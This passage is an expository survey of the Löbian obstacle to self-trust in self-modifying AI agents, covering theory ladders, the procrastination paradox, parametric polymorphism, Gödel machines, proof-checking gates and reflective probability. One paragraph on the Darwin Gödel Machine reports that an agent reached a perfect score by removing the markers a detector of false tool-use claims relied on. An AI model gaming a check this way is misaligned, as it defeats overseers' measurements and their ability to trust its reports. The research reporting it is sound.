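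Let T₁ be the original theory, T₀, plus the axiom "if T₀ proves A, then A" for each sentence A. A predecessor that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀, because the step from line 3 to line 4 is now one of its axioms. The predecessor doesn't have to predict what the successor will do or check its proofs.

The successor reasons in T₀, so it can't approve another agent that reasons in T₀. To allow two generations, the designers have to start with T₂, which adds the same kind of axioms about T₁. If they start with T₅, later agents will use T₄, T₃, T₂, T₁ and T₀. The last agent could still build a successor that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, since PA can prove the soundness of any such theory, but that successor would have to give up part of ordinary arithmetic.

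No starting point avoids the decline. Suppose the first agent combines the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest into one theory. It can approve a successor that uses any one of these theories, but it has to pick one. If it picks T₁₀₀₀, its descendants will reach T₀ after another thousand generations.

Running out of levels is probably not the worst problem, because the designers could allow for more rewrites than the agent will ever make. The axioms of T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ take little more room to write down than those of T₁, and they are no riskier, because if everything T₀ proves is true, the axioms of all the later theories are true too. But each rewrite uses up one level of trust, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake in an error message. Leaving the code alone doesn't help either, because the agent that will decide tomorrow is also a successor, and if it uses the same theory, today's agent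 can't approve it by this argument.

Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. An agent that reasons in T₅ can prove that T₄ is consistent, but its successor, which reasons in T₄, can't. This limitation would hardly matter for designing a bridge, since engineering doesn't depend on the consistency of T₄, but it is strange for an agent that is supposed to become more capable with each generation.

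### Can the agent just work out what will happen?

The commenter on *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* who wanted the AI to treat its deduction engine like any other option would reject this setup, since the AI could deduce what will happen if it keeps the engine. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* lets us test that objection, because its agents make every decision by deducing consequences. An endless line of agents decide in turn. Each can quit for a payoff of 0, explode for a payoff of -10, or continue, which passes the decision to the next agent. The first agent gets 1 for continuing, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, and each agent also counts its successors' payoffs. If they all continue, the total approaches 2. Each agent has a list of actions paired with payoffs, sorted from the highest payoff to the lowest, and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least the payoff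 paired with it.

Suppose the second agent's list starts with the question of whether exploding yields at least 2. It doesn't, so if PA is consistent, the agent will find no proof and move on. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including this one, and the second agent would explode. The first agent can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't rule out an explosion, and it can't prove that continuing will yield more than 1 − 10 = −9. It can prove that quitting yields 0, so it quits. It has followed the commenter's recommendation to deduce the results of each option, and has passed up nearly 2 units because it couldn't rule out an explosion that would not have happened.

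The commenter's method does work if every agent's list begins with continuing, paired with slightly less than the total still available. Let C be the claim that all the agents continue. If PA proves C, it also proves that continuing pays almost the full amount, so each agent's first search succeeds and all continue. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □C → C and, by Löb's theorem, C. Levine describes the same trick with two programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Despite the apparent circularity, Löb's theorem shows that the required proofs exist, so both cooperate.

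In these cases □C → C is provable because the agents act on a proof of C and so make C true, whereas a proof about a digit of pi doesn't affect the digit. The agents' success also depends on the order of their lists. In the version where the first agent quits, it doesn't trust the second because the second considers exploding, even though considering it does no harm in itself. The post concludes that this kind of reasoning isn't a robust foundation for trust in successors.

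A predecessor can sometimes rely on its successor's conclusions without being able to predict them. Suppose the successor will calculate whichever digit of pi somebody asks for, using a standard program. PA can prove that this program always gives the right digit, so the predecessor can rely on the answers without knowing any of them and without assuming that what PA proves is true. The usual reply to the commenter, that deducing the consequences works only when the predecessor can predict the successor's conclusions, is roughly right for a general-purpose deduction engine but too strong as a general claim.

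Suppose instead that the successor answers the same questions by searching for PA proofs of statements like "the digit is 7". The predecessor would like to rely on the claim that whatever PA proves about a digit is true. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove that the same digit was both 7 and 3. The claim therefore implies that PA is consistent, so PA can't prove the claim. Both successors would give the same answers, but the predecessor can approve only the first, because it knows why that program's calculation gives the right digit. All it knows about the second is that its answers have proofs.

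A finite list of options can also make prediction unnecessary. If the successor can only press the green button or the blue one, and the predecessor has proved that both work, the predecessor doesn't need to know which one the successor will press or why. It could even limit the successor's options by design, such as by removing its access to explosives. But the predecessor has to check every option it leaves available, which becomes impractical as the options multiply.

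The AI that wants to save energy has a general deduction engine, so neither method covers all the questions the AI might ask. It can work out how badly a random guesser would do, but to show that the engine would do better, it also needs a lower limit on how well the engine will do. As long as the AI can't rule out that the engine will prove falsehoods, it can prove such a limit only by running the engine's searches in advance.

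## Accepting stronger theories and other ways round Löb's theorem

Most mathematicians who accept Peano arithmetic (PA) also accept that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, even though PA itself can't prove this. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to its soundness. If that is right, we may also be able to use the thesis to work out what a machine can reasonably assume about its own proofs.

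### Does accepting a theory commit us to its soundness?

It would be strange to rely on PA's axioms and have no opinion about whether they imply 0 = 1. *Reflecting on believability* notes that philosophers often call this irrational, but adds that such a person is in a peculiar position, because she is expected to accept sentences that don't follow from the ones she has already accepted.

*A theory of implicit commitment* (2022) derives the extra commitment from a few minimal principles. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) sketches the proof, which for PA and a sentence A goes roughly like this:

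1. For each number n, PA proves "if n encodes a PA proof of A, then A". If n does encode a proof of A, then PA proves A. If it doesn't, PA can confirm that by calculation.
2. Adding all these sentences to PA's axioms would therefore produce no new theorems. We assume that a person's commitments don't depend on which of two such equivalent lists of axioms she uses.
3. PA can verify that the longer list contains the sentence for every n. We also assume that if a theory recognizes every instance of a general claim as an axiom, anyone who accepts the theory is committed to the general claim.
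4. So she is committed to "for every n, if n encodes a PA proof of A, then A", which is soundness reflection for A.

The argument depends mostly on line 3. A machine that reasons in PA can't take this step, because it can prove that every instance is provable without being able to prove the general claim. But a person who refused to take it would have to say that each of these sentences is one of her axioms but that some of them may be false. That is hard to defend if she accepts PA because she thinks its axioms are true.

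Some people instead accept a theory because it marks the limit of the reasoning they consider legitimate. *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* discusses several such positions. Finitists, for example, distrust reasoning about infinite totalities, and philosophers often identify the reasoning finitists accept with a theory weaker than PA. Ultrafinitists accept even less and doubt that exponentiation always yields a number. If accepting a theory committed these people to its soundness, they would have to accept reasoning they consider illegitimate. The paper argues that accepting a theory always commits us to a fixed core, which includes the claim that its axioms are true. A finitist can accept this core without committing herself to the theory's soundness, because getting from true axioms to true theorems requires an induction over proofs that uses a concept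 of truth her theory doesn't contain.

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, asks how a person can come to know that a theory she accepts is consistent. He argues that reflecting on the theory can give her a warranted belief in new principles without justifying them, a kind of warrant that philosophers call an entitlement. For instance, we are entitled to rely on memory without proving that it is reliable, and nobody could prove it without remembering the earlier steps of the proof. Entitlement fits soundness reflection well, since any proof of a theory's soundness has to use assumptions that the theory lacks. An agent that acts only on proof can't act on an entitlement, but its designers can do so by giving it an axiom that they are entitled to believe.

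### Climbing the ladder

Someone who accepts T₀ and then its soundness accepts T₁, and the same argument commits her to T₂. She can combine the theories from all the finite steps into one, T_ω, then add the soundness of T_ω and continue. Alan Turing studied sequences like this in 1939, adding consistency instead of soundness. He showed that the step after T_ω can prove any true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", if we describe T_ω in a suitable way. Picking the right description takes as much knowledge as deciding the statement, so building these sequences isn't a method for discovering new truths.

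Solomon Feferman returned to these ladders in the 1960s. Horsten explains in *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences* that Feferman thought our warrant for a theory already contains our warrant for its soundness. Feferman used this idea to ask how far a mathematician with a restrictive view of infinite sets could climb without giving up that view.

The thesis helps the designers of a self-modifying agent more than it helps the agent. Designers who accept PA can reasonably start the agent at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but the agent still loses one level each time it rewrites itself. It can't give its successor a stronger theory instead, because it can't prove that such a theory is sound.

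### Leaving the button for later

The most direct way to avoid losing levels is to give a theory an axiom that whatever the theory proves is true. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) consider the effect of this axiom on an agent that has a default plan, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component may suggest another action, but the agent takes it only if the suggestion comes with a valid proof that the action is at least as good as the default. With the axiom, the agent can easily approve a successor of the same design. But by Löb's theorem, it can also prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default, so any suggestion would pass.

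They also describe the procrastination paradox, a failure that needs very little logic. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Since it trusts its later self's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

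An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without the extra axiom will press the button. It can't infer that the button will be pressed from the fact that its later self will have proved that it will, so it has no proof that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. A design that removes the obstacle has to avoid the paradox some other way.

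A comment on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the agent has made a mistake, because each step passes the job on and no step completes it. The comment is right that the button gets pressed if the universe is finite or the designers build in a last agent, and a deadline is a good practical fix. But the agent in the paradox has checked its argument and found it valid by its own rules, so those rules let it prove something false. Even with a deadline for the button, we still wouldn't know what other falsehoods the agent could prove.

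### A chain of theories with no end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way for agents to keep stepping down without reaching a last theory. They use an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on (numbered in the opposite direction to the ladder), in which each theory proves that the next is sound. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, since no theory proves its own soundness. Researchers call the design Marcello's Waterfall, after Marcello Herreshoff.

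This approach fails in the button problem. Each agent can prove that its successor's proofs are sound, so each leaves the button to its successor and none presses it. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in this chain are consistent but unsound, and that a consistent theory can prove falsehoods such as "the button will be pressed at some time", which no finite amount of waiting contradicts.

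A cleverer chain of this type would not help. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, cite an earlier theorem about 2-consistent theories, which are theories that never contradict a true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a computer can check the part after "such that". The theorem says that a computer cannot list an infinite sequence of such theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. Every sound theory is 2-consistent, so if a computer can list an infinite chain in which each theory proves the next one sound, some theory in the chain must be unsound. The theory before it wrongly proves it sound and is therefore unsound too, and the same holds for each earlier theory, back to that of the agent at the start.

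Fallenstein's alternative asks for less. In this chain, which came out of work with Paul Christiano, T_n is PA plus one axiom:

If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T_{n+1} is consistent.

PA can check any particular n by calculation. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, and T_n proves that T_{n+1} is consistent.

To see why the chain is consistent, suppose that ZFC contained a contradiction and that n encoded the first proof of it. The extra axiom of T_n would then add nothing, so T_n would prove the same theorems as PA. T_{n−1} would amount to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on back to T₀. The theories from T₀ to T_n would then form a finite sequence that ZFC can prove consistent. So ZFC proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that too, since a proof of a contradiction can be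 checked, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent ZFC could do that, so T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are then consistent too, because an inconsistency in one of them would make the theory before it inconsistent.

For some goals, a predecessor can trust its successor's proofs if it knows that the successor's theory is consistent. One such goal is that the AI never destroys the world, assuming a computer could in principle check whether the world is intact at any given time. If this claim is false, it fails at some particular time, and the successor's theory can prove that by calculation. A consistent theory can't then prove the claim as well. So if the successor proves that an action will never lead to the world's destruction, the predecessor can infer that it won't. The same reasoning works for any claim that would have a checkable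 counterexample if it were false.

"The button will be pressed at some time" isn't such a claim, so an agent in this chain can't rely on its successor's proof of it and presses the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares show that the chain can still handle more than simple prohibitions. If rewards shrink over time in a computable way, the total still to come is bounded at every moment. If one plan is worse than another, adding up enough of the rewards will therefore show it, so "this plan is at least as good as that one" has the right form.

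From some point on, all the theories in this chain have the same strength by one of logicians' standard measures, so the agents don't keep getting weaker as they do on the finite ladder. Each agent must still switch to a new theory when it hands over, and PA can check any one link in the chain but can't prove that they all hold. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a write-up of a MIRI workshop, describes a practical annoyance. An agent of this type trusts a slightly modified child but not an exact copy of itself, so it wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code.

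### One theory with an unknown countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed parametric polymorphism, in which every agent uses the same theory. In a simple version, the theory T is PA with a new symbol, κ, for a whole number that T never specifies. T has trust axioms of this form, for every statement φ about κ:

If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent acts only if it has proved in T that its action will keep the world safe now and for the next κ steps. Suppose its action would put a successor that follows the same rule in charge. If κ is 0, only the present step counts, and the agent has to prove directly that its action is safe. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will act only if it has proved that the world will be safe during its own step and for κ steps after that. The trust axiom then lets the predecessor infer safety during the successor's step and for κ − 1 steps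 after it. Those are the κ steps that follow the predecessor's own, so it can approve the successor.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply because a proof of φ(κ) only yields φ(κ − 1). If φ doesn't contain κ, subtracting 1 makes no difference, but the inference still needs κ > 0, which T can't prove. T is also sound whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the trust axioms hold trivially. If κ is 1, they require only that T's theorems be true when κ is 0, which they are. The same argument covers 2, 3 and every later number. The designers can therefore conclude that the agent's actions will be safe for any number of steps they choose.

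In the button example, the agent has to prove that somebody will press the button now or within κ steps. Since κ might be 0, the agent can't rely on a successor and presses the button itself.

The missing step matters when an agent wants to rely on a copy that faces the same decision at the same time. Suppose an agent sees its copy choose an action after a long calculation, and knows that the copy acts only on proof. Copying the choice would save the agent from repeating the calculation. But the copy's proof covers κ steps, and the agent can infer safety for only κ − 1, when it needs κ to act. The workshop write-up calls this the imitation problem. A reader replied that agents perhaps shouldn't imitate, because an agent told that it is about to take a certain action would conclude that the action must be safe. The write-up now specifies that the copy decided by itself. That condition makes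 the inference harmless, but parametric polymorphism still doesn't allow it.

Yudkowsky also objected that the agent trusts its later self only because that self is later. The countdown serves the same purpose as the lower theories on the ladder.

### Acting on a proof without believing its conclusion

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver changes what the agent may act on without changing its beliefs. He adds a predicate, "is assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. From A, the agent may infer that A is assertible. But it may not assume in general that assertible sentences are true, because it would then be accepting all justifications at once, including any that rely on this assumption.

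The resulting system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't lead to a contradiction through Löb's theorem, because the system can't in general infer A from "A is assertible". Weaver also can't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, since that would bring the contradiction back. He proves that if the arithmetic he started from is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. A designer could therefore let the agent act on "A is assertible" just as it would act on A.

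Under Weaver's simpler rule, a proof that A is provable allows whatever a proof of A would. This also lets an agent act on a theorem it proved a week ago and recorded in a notebook. The workshop write-up considers a version that also covers "it is provable that A is provable" and so on, but finds that it doesn't solve the original problem of approving a successor. The predecessor knows the successor will have proved a statement that its action is safe, preceded by some number of "it is provable that" clauses. But the predecessor can't prove what that number is, and its rule for acting requires a particular one.

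### Machines that rewrite themselves on evidence

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a rewrite only after proving that the change will bring more utility than leaving the code alone. If its axioms are true, every rewrite it makes is an improvement. Such a proof is a very strong reason to trust a successor, but the machine may seldom be able to find one.

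Fallenstein and Soares show that the Löbian obstacle applies to a Gödel machine, since it can't verify a new Gödel machine that checks proofs in the same theory. It also can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than leaving its code alone. If its theory were inconsistent, its unmodified future self could prove anything and might happen to adopt the best possible policy, and the machine can't rule this out.

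Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, asks only for proof that a change to a program satisfies a stated policy. (In computing, "reflection" means a program's ability to inspect and modify itself.) Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but must supply the evidence. A small, trusted program called the gate checks the evidence and refuses the change if the evidence fails.

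In Amin's example, the program is an interpreter, which runs other programs, and the rule it uses to apply functions can be modified. The policy is that a change may add behaviour but must preserve what already works. One proposal makes a number act as multiplication when it appears where a function should be, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. The gate admits this change because it comes with a proof, written in the language Lean, that it only adds behaviour; (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

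This avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as the gate checks a finished proof about a particular change and doesn't have to prove its own theory sound. We only need to trust the gate, however capable or unreliable the proposer is. But the proof doesn't show that the change is worth making, and a policy that preserves old behaviour can't correct the mistakes in it. Amin also lets a gate be modified if a gate one level up approves, which brings back something like the logicians' ladder. Amin lists the theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

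The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent built on a fixed language model and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. Descendants that still work go into the archive even if they aren't the best so far, because a mediocre agent can have good descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

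These scores are good evidence that the later agents are better at tasks like the ones in the tests, and nobody had to prove anything about the agents to get it. The scores are weaker evidence about other tasks, and an agent can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement. In a separate experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming that they had used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

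## Truth predicates, and what probability changes

A predecessor that wants to rely on everything its successor comes to believe would like to reason from the single claim that whatever its successor believes is true. Soundness reflection for Peano arithmetic (PA) is an endless list of claims, with a separate sentence □A → A for each sentence A. To combine them into one claim, the agent has to say "for every x, if x is provable, then x is true". It can't end with just "then x", because PA refers to sentences by their code numbers, and an instance such as "if 17 is provable, then 17" has a number where a claim should be. The agent therefore needs a truth predicate, an expression within its language that applies to exactly the true sentences of that language.

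General claims about credences raise the same issue. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) considers claims like "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something". Some logics treat "the probability that … is at least 0.9" like "not", which attaches to a sentence without naming it. These logics can't express a sentence about its own probability, but they also can't express Annie's belief or the rule that every tautology has probability 1. A language that includes arithmetic and can express these general claims can also express sentences about themselves.

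### The liar sentence

A truth predicate should satisfy True(A) ↔ A for every sentence A. For example, "snow is white" is true exactly if snow is white. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory with basic arithmetic can have such a predicate for its own language. Gödel's technique for self-reference produces a sentence S, the liar, that is equivalent to "S is not true". The truth predicate also has to satisfy True(S) ↔ S. Together, these equivalences imply that S is true exactly if it isn't true, which is a contradiction.

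Provability avoids this because □A and A aren't always equivalent, so Gödel's sentence about its own unprovability causes no contradiction.

Many logicians respond to Tarski's theorem with a tower of languages, each with a truth predicate for the languages below it but none for itself. This recreates the ladder of theories for a self-modifying agent, which can call all of its successor's beliefs true only if the successor's language is lower in the tower than its own. Other logicians allow some sentences to be neither true nor false. Weaver (2025) concludes in *Truth and meaningfulness* that we shouldn't assume every meaningful sentence has a definite truth value. He also kept his assertibility predicate consistent by not making that assumption.

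### A probability instead of a truth value

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed another response in a draft that MIRI announced in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*. They objected that letting sentences be undefined makes many useful claims about a system itself undefined, not only the paradoxes. They assigned probabilities to the sentences instead, and showed that a language can contain an expression for those probabilities even though it can't contain its own truth predicate.

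The probabilities have to be coherent. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains this by describing how to build a theory at random. The procedure starts with some axioms and goes through all the sentences of the language in order. Whenever the theory so far leaves a sentence open, the procedure adds either the sentence or its negation, each with its probability given what the theory already contains. The finished theory settles every sentence. If the probabilities are coherent, the probability of each sentence is its chance of ending up in a theory built this way. So theorems have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1.

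Let P(A) be the probability that the agent actually gives to A, and let Pr(A) be the expression for that probability in the agent's own language. The draft's condition is that, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < Pr(A) < b) = 1

The condition requires that if an agent assigns A a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability lies in that range. This also applies to sentences that mention Pr. A coherent agent can't satisfy the condition trivially by being certain of every claim about its own probabilities, because some of those claims contradict each other, such as Pr(A) < 0.3 and Pr(A) > 0.6.

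### "My probability is below 0.5"

Let H be a sentence equivalent to Pr(H) < 0.5. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) gives an everyday version, adapted from an example by Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she'll be promoted is below 0.5, and Alice is bad at pretending.

If an agent always knew its own probabilities exactly, it couldn't give H any coherent probability. If P(H) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of this and so certain of H, which would make P(H) equal to 1. If P(H) were 0.5 or more, the agent would be certain that H is false, which would make P(H) equal to 0.

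Under the draft's condition, P(H) must be exactly 0.5. If P(H) were below 0.5, the agent would be certain that Pr(H) is below 0.5, so P(H) would be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(H) were above 0.5, the agent would be certain that Pr(H) is above 0.5, so P(H) would be 0, which is also a contradiction.

The agent can't know this exact value. If it were certain that Pr(H) was 0.5, it would be certain that H is false, and P(H) would be 0. It is certain that Pr(H) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and within every smaller margin of 0.5, but it gives probability 0.5 to Pr(H) being below 0.5.

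Some commenters on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the draft, were disappointed that the condition works in only one direction, but it does imply a partial converse. If the agent gives any positive probability to a ≤ Pr(A) ≤ b, then P(A) lies in that range, because otherwise the agent would be certain that Pr(A) lies outside it. One coauthor of the draft accepted the remaining imprecision, noting that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

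### Why such probabilities exist

The proof that some P meets the condition for all sentences at once starts with a guess, which can be any coherent probabilities. Some statements of the form a < Pr(A) < b are true if Pr refers to the guess. Any coherent probabilities that make the agent certain of all these statements are a response to the guess. P meets the condition exactly if it is a response to itself.

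The case of H shows how this can happen. Every response gives H probability 1 if the guess for H is below 0.5, and probability 0 if the guess is above 0.5. If the guess is exactly 0.5, the list only restricts Pr(H) to values extremely close to 0.5, so a response can give H any probability from 0 to 1. On a graph of responses against guesses, the line runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.5, and continues along the bottom. It crosses the diagonal, where response and guess are equal, at 0.5.

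Kakutani's fixed-point theorem does the same for all sentences together. The set of coherent probabilities has the required shape (it is convex and compact), and the responses have three properties the theorem needs:

- Every guess has a response, since an agent could simply be certain that Pr refers to the guess.
- Any weighted average of two responses is also a response, because both are certain of the same list.
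- If a series of guesses approaches a limit and their responses approach a limit too, the second limit is a response to the first.

The third property depends on the strict inequalities in the condition. If the limiting guess for A lies strictly between a and b, so do all guesses close enough to it, and their responses assign probability 1 to Pr(A) being in that range. Requiring exact self-knowledge would break this property. Guesses of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 for H would all have the response 1, but a guess of 0.5 would require certainty that Pr(H) is 0.5, so its only response would be 0.

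### What the existence proof leaves out

The proof doesn't show how to compute P, and no program can compute it. Suppose a program could, and let D be equivalent to "the program gives D a probability of at most 0.5". PA can verify the program's calculation. If the program's answer is 0.5 or less, PA proves D, so the answer should have been 1. If the answer is higher, PA refutes D, so it should have been 0. More generally, no program can give more than 1/2 to everything PA proves and less than 1/2 to everything PA refutes, as a comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* points out.

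No formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that match all the truths about whole numbers, so no program can compute them either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows this using Tarski's theorem. If a formula did define them, "has probability 1" would be a truth predicate for arithmetic, which the theorem rules out.

P is also logically omniscient. PA can prove what each digit of pi is, so P gives every claim about a particular digit a probability of 0 or 1. The draft therefore shows how an agent could refer to its own probabilities without contradiction, but not how it should rely on what it will believe after an hour of calculation.

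The condition often allows several different credences. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at least 0.5. Credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 all meet the condition, and it gives no reason to prefer 1.

A commenter on the post found that this freedom can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent can either take a payoff of 5 or gamble, and the gamble pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. G is a sentence equivalent to Pr(G) < 0.1. The condition makes P(G) equal to 0.1, so the gamble is worth 9. But an agent that meets the condition can still be certain it will take the 5, because it believes G would probably be true if it gambled. The condition allows this because it doesn't restrict what an agent believes about acts it is certain it won't perform.

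The sentence N, "my probability is below 1," causes a different problem. If P(N) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of N. This is a contradiction, so P(N) is 1. The agent is therefore certain that Pr(N) is below 1. The condition also makes the agent certain that Pr(N) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and above every other fraction less than 1. No ordinary number is below 1 and above all of those fractions. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses a sentence like this to prove that the agent gives probability 0 to every theory in which its numbers are the ordinary ones.

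The agent is certain that Pr(N) is less than 1 − 1/n for some whole number n, yet it gives probability 0 to this being true of any particular n. Similarly, an agent could be certain that a button will be pressed at some time while giving probability 0 to its being pressed on any particular day. This is the probabilistic version of the failure in the procrastination paradox. The post on standard models also constructs a measure that uses only ordinary numbers by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of infinitely many separate cases holds is the sum of their probabilities. But this doesn't solve the button problem, because the agent's probabilities for individual sentences stay the same.

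### The agent cannot endorse itself

Let E be the claim, in the agent's own language, that its probabilities are coherent, give probability 1 to its axioms, and meet the draft's condition for every sentence and every range. E is true of an agent like the one in the draft, but that agent has to give E a probability of 0.

The proof reuses the argument about H, which needed only coherence and the condition. E is the claim that both hold, so the agent can carry out the argument in its own language and is certain that if E is true, Pr(H) is exactly 0.5. But if Pr(H) is exactly 0.5, H is false, so the agent is certain that E and H aren't both true. Since P(H) is 0.5, P(E) can be at most 0.5.

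The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If a sentence is equivalent to "my probability is below 0.99", its probability must be 0.99. E implies that this sentence is false too, so P(E) is at most 0.01. As the threshold approaches 1, this upper bound on P(E) approaches 0.

In one way, this is worse than the Löbian obstacle. An agent that reasons in PA can't prove that PA is sound, but it doesn't have to believe that PA is unsound. The agent in the draft, however, is certain that E is false. Evidence can't correct this, because conditioning never raises a probability of 0. If the agent's successor is an exact copy, the agent is also certain that the copy's probabilities fail to meet the general condition, even though the agent's beliefs about the probability the copy gives to each particular sentence are accurate to within any margin.

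The draft concludes that Tarski's theorem is in some sense an artefact of demanding infinite precision. That is fair for claims about particular sentences, but E demands infinite precision again. H wouldn't refute a version of E that allowed a small margin of error, because that version would imply only that Pr(H) is close to 0.5. More elaborate sentences might still refute it. According to the *Walkthrough*, the draft's authors didn't know whether any useful version of the condition could be both true of an agent and believed by it.

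### Löb's theorem and high credences

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if A is provable, then A" only if it proves A. The corresponding restriction doesn't hold for a credence of 0.9, because an agent can be certain of "if Pr(A) is at least 0.9, then A" without being certain of A. For example, let A be 0 = 1. P(0 = 1) is 0, so the draft's condition makes the agent certain that Pr(0 = 1) is below 0.9. An "if" statement is true when its first half is false, so the agent is also certain that if Pr(0 = 1) is at least 0.9, then 0 = 1.

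Löb's proof used the step from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". The natural version of this step for credences needs a margin. If Pr(L) is at least 0.9, the agent should be certain only that Pr(L) is at least some number slightly below 0.9. The argument then arrives at "if Pr(L) is at least some number slightly above 0.9, then A". This isn't quite L, whose threshold is exactly 0.9, so the last steps of the proof don't follow.

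An agent can be certain that it isn't 90% confident of a contradiction, whereas PA can't prove that it doesn't prove one. The failure of Löb's theorem removes an objection to self-trust, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to think that its confident beliefs are true. An agent also shouldn't be certain that everything it is 90% confident of is true. For example, suppose B is equivalent to Pr(B) < 0.9. Then "if Pr(B) is at least 0.9, then B" means that if B is false, then B is true, which is equivalent to B. The agent gives B a probability of 0.9, so it isn't certain of the conditional. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft, also says that it doesn't resolve the Löbian obstacle, which would take a computable version of the theory and a demonstration that a self-modifying agent can use it.

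### Ranges instead of numbers

In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke proposed a theory that builds up the truth predicate in stages. At first, we can evaluate only sentences that don't mention truth, such as 0 = 0. We can then evaluate "0 = 0 is true", then sentences about that one, and so on. The liar sentence never gets a truth value, because evaluating it requires already having its truth value.

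Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper extends this approach to probability. An agent's credences are weights on possible worlds. At each stage, the probability of a sentence is at least the weight of the worlds where it has already come out true, and at most 1 minus the weight of those where it has come out false. For a sentence like "the coin landed heads", the two limits are equal. For H, they stay at 0 and 1, so its probability is a range instead of a single number.

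This also lets the agent know its own credences, if we state the principle carefully. Campbell-Moore uses "if it is true that Pr(A) is at least r, the agent is certain of it" instead of "if Pr(A) is at least r, the agent is certain of it". The two versions are equivalent for ordinary sentences. The truth predicate doesn't apply to H, so there is no contradiction. If the weights on worlds are countably additive, the approach can also prevent the agent from being certain that a button will be pressed some day while giving probability 0 to each particular day.

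In exchange, the agent gives up some of classical probability, such as assigning "H or not-H" a probability of 1. Alice also can't use a range from 0 to 1 to decide whether to start looking for another job, whereas the 2013 approach gives her a credence of 0.5 to plan with. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) argues that suspending judgement is the rational response to such sentences. That may be the right attitude, but Alice still has to decide what to do about her job.

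### Is incoherence ever rational?

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013, partly on grounds of accuracy, that sentences like H undermine the case for coherent credences. Penalizing a credence by its squared distance from the truth, as Huttegger did, works well for claims about the weather, but an agent's credence in H determines whether H is true.

Suppose the agent has credence x in H and y in not-H. If x is 0.5 or more, H is false, and the total penalty is x² + (1 − y)². This penalty is lowest, at 0.25, when x is 0.5 and y is 1. If x is below 0.5, H is true, and the penalty is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 0.25. So the most accurate credences are 0.5 in H and 1 in not-H, which add up to 1.5. The most accurate coherent credences, 0.5 in each, have a penalty of 0.5.

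Campbell-Moore shows that choosing credences this way can also require an agent to have negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and that the recommended credences depend on the scoring rule. She rejects the method and suggests judging possible credences from the perspective of the agent's current ones. This seems right, because an agent following Caie's method picks the credence that would make H's truth value convenient instead of estimating how likely H is, and so has credence 0.5 in H while being certain that H is false.

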